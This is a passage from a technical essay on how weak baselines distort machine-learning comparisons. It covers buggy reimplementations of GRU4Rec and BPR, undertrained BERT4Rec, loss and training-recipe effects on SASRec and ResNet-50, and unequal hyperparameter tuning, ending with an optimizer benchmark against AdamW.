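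The next table shows how far each version fell below the full official one. The ranges cover all five datasets, both loss functions where available, and both recall@20 and MRR@20. MRR@20 is the average of scores based on the correct item's rank, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on, and zero outside the top 20.

| Version | Official version cut to match | Third-party version as published | Third-party version after repair |
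|---|---|---|---|
| GRU4REC-pytorch | 29–64% | 60–99% | 37–87% |
| Torch-GRU4Rec | 0–19% | 1–27% | No further repair |
| GRU4Rec_Tensorflow | 32–62% | 43–94% | 32–67% |
| KerasGRU4Rec | 1–15% | 6–38% | 0–21% |
| Recpack | 0–23% | 5–51% | 5–56% |

Some of these ranges are wider than those in the study's own text, which gives 75–99% for GRU4REC-pytorch as published.

Whether bugs or missing features caused the larger loss varied by implementation. In their conference slides, Hidasi and Czapp report that GRU4Rec_Tensorflow had a median loss of 81% from bugs and 47% from missing features, while KerasGRU4Rec had a median loss of 10% from bugs and 12% from missing features. Torch-GRU4Rec was the only version close to the original, with a median total loss of 8%, mostly from missing features.

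Repairs did not always help. On the Coveo dataset, the recall of Recpack's version with BPR-max was 33% below the official version's before the repairs and 51% below it afterward. One possible reason is that every version ran with hyperparameters chosen for the official one, which may have suited the repaired code less well.

### Two bugs in GRU4REC-pytorch

GRU4REC-pytorch applied a step called softmax twice. Softmax turns a list of scores *s* into probabilities *p* that add up to 1:

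**pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)**

Suppose three items have scores of 5, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. Applying softmax again to these probabilities gives a much flatter result of about 0.567, 0.218 and 0.215, because its inputs now all lie between 0 and 1.

A double softmax keeps the items in the same order, so the output looks plausible, but it harms training, when the model should learn to give the right item a high probability. With 100 candidates, the right item's probability cannot exceed 2.7%, however good the model is. At the start of training, when all 100 candidates look equally likely, the correction to the right item's score is 100 times smaller than it should be. The code made this worse by applying softmax before sampling the wrong items instead of afterwards, which Hidasi and Czapp link to small corrections and slow learning.

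During testing, the same code also failed to clear the hidden state when a session ended, so suggestions for one shopper partly reflected what the previous shopper had clicked. Fixing this raised recall on Diginetica from 0.7% to 23.7% with BPR-max, but only from 4.6% to 5.0% with cross-entropy.

In training, the code cleared hidden states too often. It kept a list of new sessions whose hidden states it needed to clear, but it updated the list only when a session ended. If a new session began and no session ended at the next step, the code cleared the new session's hidden state again, and the model lost the information from the first click.

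KerasGRU4Rec had the same training bug, but fixing it along with another small fault changed recall by less than 1% on every dataset. The sessions are short and each batch holds dozens of them, so a session probably ends at almost every step and the list is rarely out of date. A bug that looks serious in the code may have little effect on results, and measuring that effect requires a test against the original.

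### How far to trust the GRU4Rec figures

Hidasi has an interest in showing that GRU4Rec is stronger than other people's results suggest. He and Czapp also tuned only the full official version, trying 200 hyperparameter settings on each dataset. They then gave the third-party versions the best settings, or as many of them as each version supported. Tuning a third-party version directly might improve its score.

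The cut-down official versions have the same disadvantage, because they inherited their settings from the full version. In the notes to the official code (hidasib's *GRU4Rec* repository), Hidasi recommends tuning separately for each kind of embedding because the best settings can differ. The losses in the table therefore come partly from inadequate tuning and probably overstate the rebuild error.

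Still, tuning is unlikely to fix a version that has lost over 90% of its score, and anyone can inspect the bugs in the public code. Some of these versions are also so slow that few researchers would try 200 settings. On Rees46, the largest dataset, one pass through the training data with cross-entropy took about six minutes with the official version, 14 hours with Recpack and 34 hours with KerasGRU4Rec. The last two were slower because they scored every item at every step.

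The study doesn't show how many published comparisons are wrong. GRU4REC-pytorch and GRU4Rec_Tensorflow each had more than 200 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity, but nobody knows how many papers used them. Hidasi and Czapp note that papers report inconsistent scores for GRU4Rec, as one would expect if researchers had used different versions.

### BPR in public libraries

*Revisiting BPR* (Milogradskii, Lashinin and colleagues, 2024), a study by people with no stake in the original model, found similar problems when it examined Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), a baseline from 2009 whose paper had more than 6,600 citations by May 2024. BPR usually relies on matrix factorisation, which gives each user and item a list of numbers and multiplies the two lists to predict how well the user and item match.

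BPR learns from pairs of items. For a user *u*, an item *i* that the user has chosen and an item *j* that the user has not, it minimises

**−log σ(r(u,i) − r(u,j))**

where *r* is the predicted score and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen item scores well above the other one.

BPR's creators helped to write an implementation in a library called MyMediaLite. It is written in C#, whereas most recommender research uses Python, and it cannot run on graphics processors. Milogradskii and colleagues compared it with eight other public libraries, and only one, Elliot, had all the original features. The original has three separate regularisation settings, which control how strongly training keeps the parameters small for users, chosen items and unchosen items. Five libraries replaced them with a single setting. Libraries also commonly changed the optimiser.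 The original uses plain stochastic gradient descent, but LightFM uses Adagrad and RecBole uses Adam, which both adjust the step size for each parameter.

The effect of dropping a feature depended on the dataset. Separate regularisation settings raised the score by 6% over a single one on MovieLens-20M, a set of film ratings, but lowered it on the Million Song Dataset.

Milogradskii and colleagues then wrote their own version and searched for the best combination of features. They added a method, from a 2014 paper by BPR's creators, for picking unchosen items that are hard for the model to distinguish from chosen ones. Neither MyMediaLite nor the other libraries included this method. The scores below are NDCG@100, which is higher when a model places held-out items nearer the top of a list of 100.

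| Model | MovieLens-20M | Million Song Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| BPR, tuned version by Milogradskii and colleagues | 0.401 | 0.329 |
| BPR in Cornac | 0.369 | 0.311 |
| BPR in Implicit | 0.288 | 0.257 |
| BPR in LightFM | 0.184 | 0.058 |
| BPR in RecBole | 0.179 | 0.012 |
| Most popular items for everyone | 0.191 | 0.058 |
| Mult-VAE | 0.416 | 0.297 |
| EASE | 0.422 | 0.391 |

Milogradskii and colleagues summarise the losses as up to 50%, but some losses in their table are larger. RecBole's version scored 56% below their own implementation on MovieLens-20M and 96% below it on the Million Song Dataset. Neither RecBole's nor LightFM's version beat a list of the most popular items. Poor tuning is less likely to explain these losses than those in the GRU4Rec study, because Milogradskii and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters of each of these four libraries.

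These losses are relative to an improved BPR, so they overstate the rebuild error. Without the 2014 addition, the researchers' own version scored 0.388 on MovieLens-20M and about 0.313 on the Million Song Dataset. Cornac's version scored 5% lower on the first and almost the same on the second, so it seems to be a sound implementation.

The researchers suspect that the optimisers caused the failures of LightFM and RecBole, but their own tests give this only limited support, at least for RecBole. When they switched their own version to Adam, its score fell by 2% on MovieLens-20M and 6% on the Million Song Dataset. Something else probably went wrong in RecBole's version or in how the researchers ran it.

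The choice of library can determine whether BPR beats Mult-VAE, a neural recommender from 2018. On the Million Song Dataset, the tuned BPR beat Mult-VAE by 10%, and Cornac's BPR, without the 2014 addition, beat it by about 5%. A researcher who had used RecBole's BPR would have found Mult-VAE 25 times better.

The 10% lead should be treated with some caution because Milogradskii and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the number of training passes for Mult-VAE, but trained over a thousand models on each dataset to find the best BPR. Mult-VAE beat BPR on MovieLens-20M, and EASE, a simple linear model, beat both models on both datasets. The result shows that BPR is a much stronger baseline than many papers suggest, but not that it is generally better than Mult-VAE.

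Scores also differ between implementations of other popular baselines. Petrov and Macdonald (2022) compared four implementations of BERT4Rec in *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* and found that the scores differed.

### The case for shared libraries

Despite these failures, there are good reasons to keep using shared libraries. They put every model under one protocol and let more people run a fair range of baselines. Hidasi and Czapp give the example of a researcher with little programming experience, who might struggle with code in C but manage with a module for Keras, a simpler Python framework.

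Public code is also easier to correct than a private rebuild. Both studies above relied on the libraries' code being public, and users also report and fix faults. Two first-time contributors to Recommenders made corrections that could affect results, according to the version 1.2.0 notes in its *Releases*. One fixed the way the library built users' reading histories from a news dataset, and the other fixed an error in reading data for a sequential recommender.

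Said and Bellogín call shared frameworks clear progress. Elliot, RecBole and Cornac were the most common frameworks in the 50 reproducibility papers they reviewed, although a fair number of papers named none. BPR and GRU-based models were among the six most common algorithms, so an error in a framework's implementation of either could also affect reproducibility papers.

Libraries make comparisons fairer mostly through their evaluation code, while their reimplementations of models carry most of the risk. Hidasi and Czapp would therefore build libraries in a different order, with researchers first agreeing on tasks, datasets and scoring code, then letting authors plug in their own models, and only then adding a few well-known baselines. This would avoid many reimplementations, but somebody would still have to get old official code running, and that difficulty is one reason people turned to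 libraries.

### What had changed by 2026

Hidasi and Czapp released official PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of GRU4Rec with their study, having validated them against the original, so people who want the model in a modern framework no longer need an unofficial version. In the notes to the hidasib repository, Hidasi still advises against unofficial versions and writes that others found since the study are "no better". He mentions no repairs to the six versions in the study.

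At least one library, Cornac (2026), now has a much more complete version of GRU4Rec. It includes shared embeddings, BPR-max and extra negative samples. It also has momentum in the optimiser and a correction for biased sampling, two smaller features that all the versions in the study lacked.

Cornac's default settings differ from Hidasi's advice, however. The default batch size is 512, while the best batch sizes in the official notes range from 32 to 240. The sampling correction is off, although Hidasi usually recommends it with cross-entropy, Cornac's default loss. Cornac also shuffles the training data, whereas Hidasi keeps sessions in chronological order so that the last updates reflect recent behaviour. A researcher who runs Cornac's version without tuning may still get a weak baseline.

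Microsoft Recommenders, now called Recommenders, renamed its model without changing the design. The library's documentation now lists the model as "GRU" and cites the 2014 paper that introduced the GRU. The code still uses item categories and combines the hidden state with each candidate before scoring. Another documentation page still lists the same design as GRU4Rec. The new name should prevent future confusion, but it doesn't correct papers that already used the model as GRU4Rec.

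In May 2026, *refator* (ds-wook, 2026) proposed moving this model from TensorFlow to PyTorch. When a reviewer asked for a comparison with the old version, the contributor ran both on the same data with the same listed hyperparameters. The PyTorch version ranked items less well, with an NDCG@2, which covers only the top two places, 16% lower than the TensorFlow version's (0.307 compared with 0.364).

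The contributor attributed this to normal variation between frameworks and found no evidence of a bug. But the new version also started from larger weights, used a slightly different formula for the GRU and, at the reviewer's suggestion, had an extra input identifying the user. With only one run of each version, nobody can tell how much each change affected the result. The proposal was still open in June.

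New code also keeps appearing under GRU4Rec's name. A Keras tutorial, *Sequential retrieval [GRU4Rec]* (Sharma and Hertschuh, 2025), applies the name to a film recommender. The hopwise library's GRU4Rec class cites a 2016 paper by a different group, and the library's developers acknowledge that they could implement only part of that paper. A results table that lists "GRU4Rec" without naming the implementation could therefore refer to any of several models.

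## Training length and training recipes

A faithful implementation can still be a weak baseline if it is trained too briefly or its learning rate is lowered too early. Such a model is underfitted, meaning it could have learned more from its data. The code doesn't crash and the training error falls, so the low score looks like the best the model can do.

Papers often leave out details needed to reconstruct the training schedule. *BERT4Rec* (2019), which introduced a popular recommender of the same name, gives the optimiser, the batch size, the starting learning rate and the fact that the rate falls linearly during training, but not the number of training steps. Readers cannot reconstruct the schedule without that number, because the rate falls ten times as fast over 400,000 steps as over four million. The released code contains a step count, and most users will assume that this setting produced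 the published scores.

A training curve can be misleading too. In the popular cosine schedule, the learning rate at step *t* of a run planned to last *T* steps is

**η(t) = η₀ × (1 + cos(πt/T)) / 2**

where η₀ is the starting rate. Near the end the rate is close to zero, so the model almost stops changing and its curve flattens, whether or not it has finished learning. At step 1,500 the rate is 15% of its starting value if *T* is 2,000, but 69% if *T* is 4,000. The ranking of two optimisers can also flip during this decline.

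*The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) gives an example from a memory task on which models score at chance for a long time and then suddenly succeed. When the schedule length *T* was 2,000 steps, the baseline solved the task in 3 of 16 runs. When *T* was 4,000, with the same random seeds, it solved the task in 11 runs by step 2,000 and in 13 by the end. The new method still did better, solving the task in all 16 runs on the longer schedule, but most of the baseline's failures at *T* = 2,000 had come from the schedule.

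More training doesn't always help. In *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026), two small language models scored almost the same on a grammar test after 20 passes through their data as after 10.

### BERT4Rec and its default settings

BERT4Rec and its main rival, SASRec (2018), are both Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. SASRec reads a person's history from left to right and learns to predict the next item at every position. BERT4Rec learns to fill in randomly hidden items using the items on both sides. To make a recommendation, it adds a hidden item to the end of the history and predicts what it is.

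In the 2019 paper, BERT4Rec beat SASRec on four datasets, by 5% to 14% in NDCG@10. When each user has one held-out item, NDCG@10 is the average over users of

**1 / log₂(1 + rank)**

with a value of zero if the item is outside the top ten. First place earns 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29.

Petrov and Macdonald checked whether later papers agreed. Of the 370 papers that had cited BERT4Rec by March 2022, 40 were peer-reviewed and compared it with SASRec, with 134 comparisons on 46 datasets. They counted a win only if one model was better on every metric. BERT4Rec won 86 comparisons (64%), SASRec won 32 (24%) and 16 (12%) were ties.

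Some of the disagreement comes from differences between datasets. BERT4Rec won seven of eight comparisons on Steam, a dataset of video games, and none of five on Amazon toys. But papers also disagreed when they used the same dataset. On MovieLens-1M, a set of a million film ratings, BERT4Rec won 13 comparisons, lost three and tied two.

Petrov and Macdonald then ran three public implementations of BERT4Rec with their default settings, along with a new one of their own. These are the results on MovieLens-1M:

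| Model | NDCG@10 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| BERT4Rec in RecBole | 0.055 | 5.7 hours |
| BERT4Rec, official code | 0.081 | 44 minutes |
| SASRec | 0.108 | 5 minutes |
| BERT4Rec-VAE, a third-party version | 0.131 | 18 minutes |
| BERT4Rec, Petrov and Macdonald's version | 0.152 | 48 minutes |

The best BERT4Rec implementation scored nearly three times as high as the worst, and SASRec scored between them. A researcher using the official code or RecBole would have concluded that SASRec was the better model, while one using either of the other implementations would have concluded that BERT4Rec was.

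The main problem with the official code was that its default training was too short. It trains for 400,000 steps by default, which took 42 minutes in this experiment. To come within 5% of the published scores on MovieLens-1M, it needed about 15 times as long for recall and 30 times as long (21 hours) for NDCG@10. When the model had to rank every film, the default run reached only about half the NDCG@10 of the longest run. Petrov and Macdonald avoided this problem by training their own version until its validation error had not improved for 200 passes. With its default settings, that version matched the published recall on three of the four datasets.

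Short training doesn't explain all the low scores. RecBole's version trained for longer than any other and scored lowest, though Petrov and Macdonald did not test whether training it even longer would help. On Amazon's beauty products, the official code did not come close to its published scores even with 16 times the default training, and the best version they ran was still 23% below the published recall. A longer run of the official code probably also lowers the learning rate more slowly, so the experiment can't separate the effect of extra steps from that of the slower decay.

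Papers that introduced newer models seem to have used underfitted versions of BERT4Rec. Petrov and Macdonald collected published recall@10 values for MovieLens-1M, and their own BERT4Rec reached 0.282.

| New model | Its recall@10 | BERT4Rec in the same paper | Published lead | Lead over 0.282 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuoRec | 0.294 | 0.132 | 0.162 | 0.012 |
| NOVA-BERT | 0.286 | 0.252 | 0.034 | 0.004 |
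| LightSANs | 0.228 | 0.221 | 0.007 | −0.054 |

DuoRec loses more than 90% of its lead against the stronger baseline, and LightSANs falls behind it. These numbers come from different papers, so other settings, such as how much of each user's history the models received, may explain some of the differences.

### SASRec with BERT4Rec's loss

SASRec was a weak baseline too, for a different reason. Let *r₊* be the score a model gives to the right item and *r₋* its score for a wrong item drawn at random. SASRec's original loss, binary cross-entropy, is

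**−log σ(r₊) − log(1 − σ(r₋))**

where σ converts a score into a probability. BERT4Rec uses full cross-entropy, which compares the right item with every item in the catalogue:

**−log( exp(r₊) / Σᵢ exp(rᵢ) )**

MovieLens-1M has 3,416 films. At each position in a user's history, SASRec's loss adjusts the scores of two films, while BERT4Rec's adjusts the scores of all 3,416.

Klenitskiy and Vasilev (2023), in *Turning Dross Into Gold Loss*, changed only SASRec's loss function, replacing it with full cross-entropy. Its NDCG@10 on MovieLens-1M rose from 0.134 to 0.182, while BERT4Rec scored 0.154. SASRec also overtook BERT4Rec on three other datasets, by 8% to 75%, and came within 3% of it on Steam. Negative sampling with about 1,000 wrong items worked nearly as well.

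But Klenitskiy and Vasilev's BERT4Rec may not have finished training. They allowed it 200 passes through the data, and its best result on MovieLens-1M came at pass 197. *gSASRec* (2023), by the researchers behind the BERT4Rec replication, reports a similar comparison in which both models trained until they had gone 200 passes without improving. SASRec's lead there was about 5% and not statistically significant.

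On MovieLens-1M, the winner therefore changed with each repair:

| Training | SASRec NDCG@10 | BERT4Rec NDCG@10 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official BERT4Rec code with default settings | 0.108 | 0.081 | SASRec |
| Petrov and Macdonald's fully trained BERT4Rec | 0.108 | 0.152 | BERT4Rec |
| Full cross-entropy for both, at most 200 passes for BERT4Rec | 0.182 | 0.154 | SASRec |
| Full cross-entropy for both, longer training | 0.169 | 0.161 | Neither clearly |

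*gSASRec* also reports results for each model with each loss, on MovieLens-1M and Steam. Switching from a loss that uses one random wrong item to full cross-entropy raised NDCG@10 by 24% to 45%. Switching from SASRec to BERT4Rec with the same loss changed NDCG@10 by −12% to +3%.

These results contradict the 2019 paper, which credited much of BERT4Rec's lead to reading a history in both directions. The paper's evidence was that BERT4Rec still beat SASRec when it hid only one item at a time. But that version of BERT4Rec used full cross-entropy while SASRec used its original loss, so the experiment could not separate the effect of reading in both directions from the effect of the loss.

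Changing the training targets can also improve SASRec. In *Effective and Efficient Training for Sequential Recommendation using Recency Sampling*, Petrov and Macdonald (2022) trained it to predict items from anywhere in a history, choosing recent items more often. On a larger MovieLens dataset, this version beat a fully trained BERT4Rec by 16% with 93% less training time.

### SASRec as a baseline for newer models

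Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Closing the Performance Gap in Generative Recommenders*, tested SASRec against a newer kind of recommender that generates a short code for each item it suggests. TIGER, a well-known model of this kind, has a published recall@10 of 6.4% on Amazon's beauty products, compared with 6.1% for SASRec. The paper's own run of SASRec in its official form reached 6.3%. Full cross-entropy raised this to 8.7%, and randomly cropping histories and shuffling items with the same timestamp raised it to 9.7%.

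TIGER had narrowly led the baseline but now trailed it by a wide margin. The stronger baseline also made it harder for Lepage and colleagues to show an improvement with the generative model they were proposing. Their model roughly tied with the baseline on the small datasets and beat it on most of the large ones.

*eSASRec* (Tikhonovich, Spirina and colleagues, 2025) compared SASRec's and BERT4Rec's training methods using the same layers and loss for both. SASRec's method did better on three datasets, by 4% to 16%. The researchers had chosen the shared hyperparameters for a version of SASRec, which may have helped it. HSTU, a newer industrial model, still beat their updated SASRec on two of the three datasets.

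Some published improvements over SASRec also hold when the models are rebuilt. In *A Systematic Replicability and Comparative Study of BSARec and SASRec*, D'Ercoli, Di Teodoro and Siciliano (2025) rebuilt both models in one framework and found that BSARec, a later variant, still performed better, though by less than its creators had reported.

Full cross-entropy is not always the better loss. In *A Redundancy Reduction Approach for Controllable Sequential Recommendations* (2026), it raised SASRec's NDCG@10 on MovieLens-1M and Amazon beauty-product data but lowered it by 13% on Yelp and Gowalla, two datasets of visits to places. Klenitskiy and Vasilev, however, had found that it doubled the score on their version of Yelp. A researcher who wants a strong SASRec therefore has to try more than one loss.

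The choice of training loss still varied in 2026. *Reasoning over Semantic IDs Enhances Generative Recommendation* (2026) includes a SASRec baseline trained with binary cross-entropy alongside several newer models trained with full cross-entropy. In *Break the Optimization Barrier of LLM-Enhanced Recommenders* (2026), SASRec, BERT4Rec and GRU4Rec all use full cross-entropy for fairness.

### Old designs with modern recipes

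A training recipe is everything about how a model trains apart from its design, including the schedule, the optimiser, the loss and any random changes to the training data. Recipes improve over time, so a baseline can become outdated even if its original authors trained it well.

The best-known case is ResNet-50. Some of the tricks that raised its accuracy after 2015 also changed its design. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) kept the original design and searched for a better training recipe. Their model classified 80.4% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard PyTorch version. When they trained the model with 100 different random seeds under a similar recipe, the scores ranged only from 79.5% to 80.0%, so the choice of seed can't explain a gain of more than four points.

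Their best recipe used 600 passes through the data, while the standard one used 90. But a 100-pass recipe with smaller training images still reached 78.1%, so about half of the gain needed only 10 extra passes. The new recipes blend pairs of training images, distort images more strongly, and use a different optimiser and a cosine learning-rate schedule. They also replace cross-entropy with a form of binary cross-entropy, the opposite of the change that helped SASRec. However, the ResNet version scores every possible label, while SASRec's original loss scored only one wrong item.

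Newer designs can depend just as heavily on the recipe. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026), a modern recipe raised the accuracy of vision transformers, which apply the Transformer design to images, by 6 to 15 points on three small datasets.

A similar problem arose with language models that turn text into representations for tasks such as classification. ModernBERT's creators reported that it beat the older DeBERTaV3, but they did not disclose its training data. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) compared the two designs by training ModernBERT on the same data as a French version of DeBERTaV3. DeBERTaV3 learned more from the same amount of data and did better on the benchmarks overall, while ModernBERT was faster. The test covered only one language, but it suggests that at least part of ModernBERT's reported lead came from its data.

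Researchers who look for large improvements may also select undertrained baselines. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) reports a test of a new way to set learning rates, using accuracies stored in a public collection of models as baselines. When the researchers retrained 19 of the baselines, they found that the stored accuracies were 12.8 points too low for the four models their method had selected and 1.4 points too high for the 13 it had not. After retraining, only about a fifth of an apparent gain remained. The sample is small, but the effect makes sense because a baseline with an unusually low score leaves the most room for improvement.

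### Which recipe an old model should get

Researchers disagree about whether a baseline should train with its original recipe, the new method's recipe or the best recipe anyone can find for it. Wightman and colleagues' results show how much the choice can matter. They developed one 300-pass recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, and compared the two models. The table combines their results with the earlier published scores.

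| Recipes | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | DeiT-S's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's earlier published recipe | 76.1% | 79.8% | 3.7 |
| DeiT-S's new recipe for both | 79.2% | 80.4% | 1.2 |
| ResNet-50's new recipe for both | 79.9% | 79.6% | −0.3 |
| Each model's own new recipe | 79.9% | 80.4% | 0.5 |

The reversal in the third row is fragile because ResNet-50's score comes from a run that was 0.13 points above the average for that recipe. On a second set of test images, DeiT-S was slightly ahead even with ResNet-50's recipe. The fall from 3.7 points to 0.5, however, is much larger than the variation between runs.

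Using the original recipe tests the old model as published. This takes little work and leaves the researcher few choices that could favour either side, but it gives the new design credit for years of progress in training. In the example, most of the 3.7 points would have been wrongly credited to the new design.

Training both models with a shared recipe removes that progress from the comparison and requires only one more training run. The comparison then measures the effect of the design under that recipe. The shared recipe is usually the new method's, which its developers will normally have adjusted until their own model did well. Wightman and colleagues therefore argue that a shared recipe is not enough for a fair comparison. Their best recipe for ResNet-50 lowered the accuracy of ViT-B, a larger vision transformer, from 81.8% to 80.4%.

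They would ideally give each design its own best recipe. They write accuracy as *f(A, T, N)*, where *A* is the design, *T* the recipe and *N* the noise. A fair test of two designs then compares

**max over T of f(A₁, T, N)** with **max over T of f(A₂, T, N)**

Training each design with the best recipe found for it measures what the design can do. In practice, as Wightman and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can search every recipe. The result therefore depends on how extensively the researchers searched, and a longer search is more likely to select a run that scored well by chance. A better recipe may also appear later, as it did for ResNet-50.

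The line between training recipe and model design is also not always clear. Training SASRec with full cross-entropy leaves its network unchanged, so most people would still call the result SASRec. Tikhonovich and colleagues also replaced its layers and gave the model a new name. Hiding random items is part of how BERT4Rec trains, but it also helps define the model. If BERT4Rec instead read from left to right and predicted the next item, it would be almost the same as SASRec.

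An imperfectly matched comparison can still support a conclusion if researchers know which side the mismatch favours. *Supervision, Not Architecture* (2026) compares transformers with R2D2, an older network that finds matching points in photographs. The researchers retrained R2D2 on the same data, but only the transformers had an extra term in their loss. Removing that term from one transformer lowered its score on an image-matching test from 20.9 to 18.7, so the mismatch probably helped the transformers. R2D2 was still ahead, and its lead would probably have been larger if all the models had used the same loss.

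## Unequal hyperparameter tuning

A method usually scores closer to its best when researchers try more hyperparameter settings. A group that tries 100 settings for its own model and one for the baseline will probably report a lead even if the two methods are equally good. This lead is the difference between the two methods' tuning shortfalls, meaning how far each scores below what it would with its best settings. A short formula gives the lead's expected size.

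### How extra trials raise a score

Suppose researchers draw *n* hyperparameter settings at random, train a model with each and keep the best one. Call each training run a trial, and let *F(v)* be the probability that a single trial scores *v* or less. The best of *n* trials scores *v* or less only if all of them do, and because the trials are independent, this happens with probability *F(v)ⁿ*. Similarly, the best score is below *v* with probability *F(v⁻)ⁿ*, where *F(v⁻)* is the probability that one trial scores less than *v*. Subtracting the second from the first gives the probability that the best score is exactly *v*. The expected best score is then the sum of all possible scores, each multiplied by its probability:

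**E[best of n] = Σ v · [F(v)ⁿ − F(v⁻)ⁿ]**

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues derived this formula in *Show Your Work* (2019) so that researchers could report how a model's score depends on its tuning budget. If each trial is equally likely to score 70, 72 or 74, the average score is 72 for one trial, 72.9 for the best of two and 73.7 for the best of five.

The table shows how far the best score lies above the average for two hypothetical, equally good methods whose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point.

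| Trials | Expected best score, in points above the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If the baseline gets one trial and the new method gets 20, the new method will lead by 1.87 points on average even if the two are equally good. With five trials for the baseline, the false lead falls to 0.70 points. The first few trials matter most, so a baseline that researchers run once with default settings is at the greatest disadvantage.

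Real scores are rarely normally distributed. A handful of trials is enough when most settings work about equally well, but a search may need dozens if only a narrow range works.

Researchers normally pick the best trial on validation data and then report its score on separate test data. This removes the advantage of running more trials if the trials differed only by luck on the validation data, but not if some settings really are better. Experiments in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) showed that when validation and test scores are correlated, as they seem to be in a hyperparameter search, training more models also raises the chosen model's test score. A new model that was tuned more may therefore really be better than the baseline as the researchers ran it, but it would be wrong to credit the method with a lead that came from the extra tuning.

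Dodge and colleagues found signs of unequal tuning in a published comparison. A 2018 paper introduced SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and a new model called DGEM that beat three baselines. Dodge and colleagues tuned all four models by random search and estimated how many trials each needed, on average, to match its published score. The simplest baseline, which measures word overlap, needed two trials, while DGEM needed 20. With more trials, all four models beat their published scores by a wide margin, and which model came first depended on the number of trials. The gap may also reflect that DGEM is harder to tune, and they had to choose the search ranges themselves because the 2018 paper did not give any.

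Readers can rarely check whether the models being compared were tuned equally. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing, Dodge and colleagues found that 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges searched.

Tuning baselines less than one's own method is sometimes called "baseline nerfing", after gamers' slang for weakening a character or weapon. It counts as a questionable research practice rather than fraud, partly because it can happen by accident. Researchers know their own model well and keep adjusting it during development. They may add the baselines shortly before a deadline, and they have little reason to keep tuning one that their model already beats.

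### Estimating the curve from a few dozen trials

In practice nobody knows *F*, so Dodge and colleagues estimate it from the trials that researchers have already run. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this makes the estimate of the expected best score too low on average. For example, if two trials score 70 and 74, the best score is 74, but the method estimates 73 because it redraws two scores from the pair and can draw 70 twice. Tang and colleagues proposed an alternative that never draws the same trial twice. In one of their simulations with 25 trials, the original estimate was low enough to put the worse of two networks ahead.

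Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. They agreed that their original estimate is biased but showed that the unbiased one varies more from one set of trials to the next. When they simulated searches of 15 to 30 trials for two text classifiers, the unbiased estimate led to the wrong choice of model more often.

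This dispute doesn't affect the example with normal scores, where *F* is known and the formula is exact. But the formula assumes that researchers choose settings at random, so it doesn't describe searches in which they use each result to choose the next setting, as people do when they tune by hand.

### Why equal trial counts can still be unfair

Even when two methods get the same number of tuning trials, which one performs better can depend on that number. Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with a convolutional neural network on sorting film-review sentences into five classes by sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy when each method got fewer than about ten trials, but the neural network overtook it with more.

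The two methods also differ in how long each trial takes. The neural network took 39 seconds to train on a GPU, and logistic regression took 1.6 seconds on a CPU. Researchers who gave both methods equal time instead of an equal number of trials could try about 25 settings of logistic regression for each setting of the network.

Search ranges can bias a comparison even when each method gets the same number of trials. Suppose two methods can reach the same best score, but good settings make up half of the range searched for one and a twentieth of the range searched for the other. A random search of 20 trials will almost certainly find a good setting for the first method, but has a 36% chance of missing them all for the second (0.95²⁰). Dodge and colleagues point out that researchers may know better where to search for common or well-understood models. Equal trial counts can therefore favour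 an old baseline as well as a new method.

Dodge and colleagues conclude that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair, but some results are still useful when tuning budgets are unequal. If the model with the smaller budget wins, giving it more tuning would not reverse the result. If the model with the larger budget wins, its lead could come from the model, the budget or both. They give the example of an older language model that other researchers had tuned with 1,500 rounds of automated search. A new model that beats it with less tuning is probably better, but one that loses to it may only need more tuning.

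### AdamW as an undertuned baseline

The clearest evidence on tuning comes from optimizers for training language models. AdamW has been the standard for years, and many papers have proposed replacements that supposedly train a model up to twice as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025; revised October 2026) tested ten of these alternatives against a carefully tuned AdamW.

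Researchers cannot tune eleven optimizers fully on large models, so Wen and colleagues worked in three phases. They measured training data relative to the "Chinchilla" amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter.

- **Full search on small models.** The researchers started near the settings recommended in each optimizer's own paper. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, tried every value on a fixed list, and kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no single change helped. For AdamW the search covered eight hyperparameters, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, which pulls the model's weights slightly towards zero at each step. They did this in six settings, with models of 130 to 520 million parameters and up to eight times the Chinchilla amount of data.
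- **Partial search on more data.** Many hyperparameters made little difference or had one value that worked well in all six settings. Wen and colleagues fixed these and tuned only the others in six further settings. AdamW had four hyperparameters left to tune, and Muon, one of the strongest alternatives, had only the learning rate.
- **Prediction for larger models.** For each remaining hyperparameter, they fitted a formula that predicts its best value from the model size and the amount of data. They used it to choose settings for models of 1.2 billion parameters. As a check, they also ran a full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss it found.

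They measured each optimizer's speedup by the data it saves:

**speedup = data AdamW needs to reach a given loss / data the other optimizer needs to reach it**

If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens to reach a loss that another optimizer reaches with 10 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

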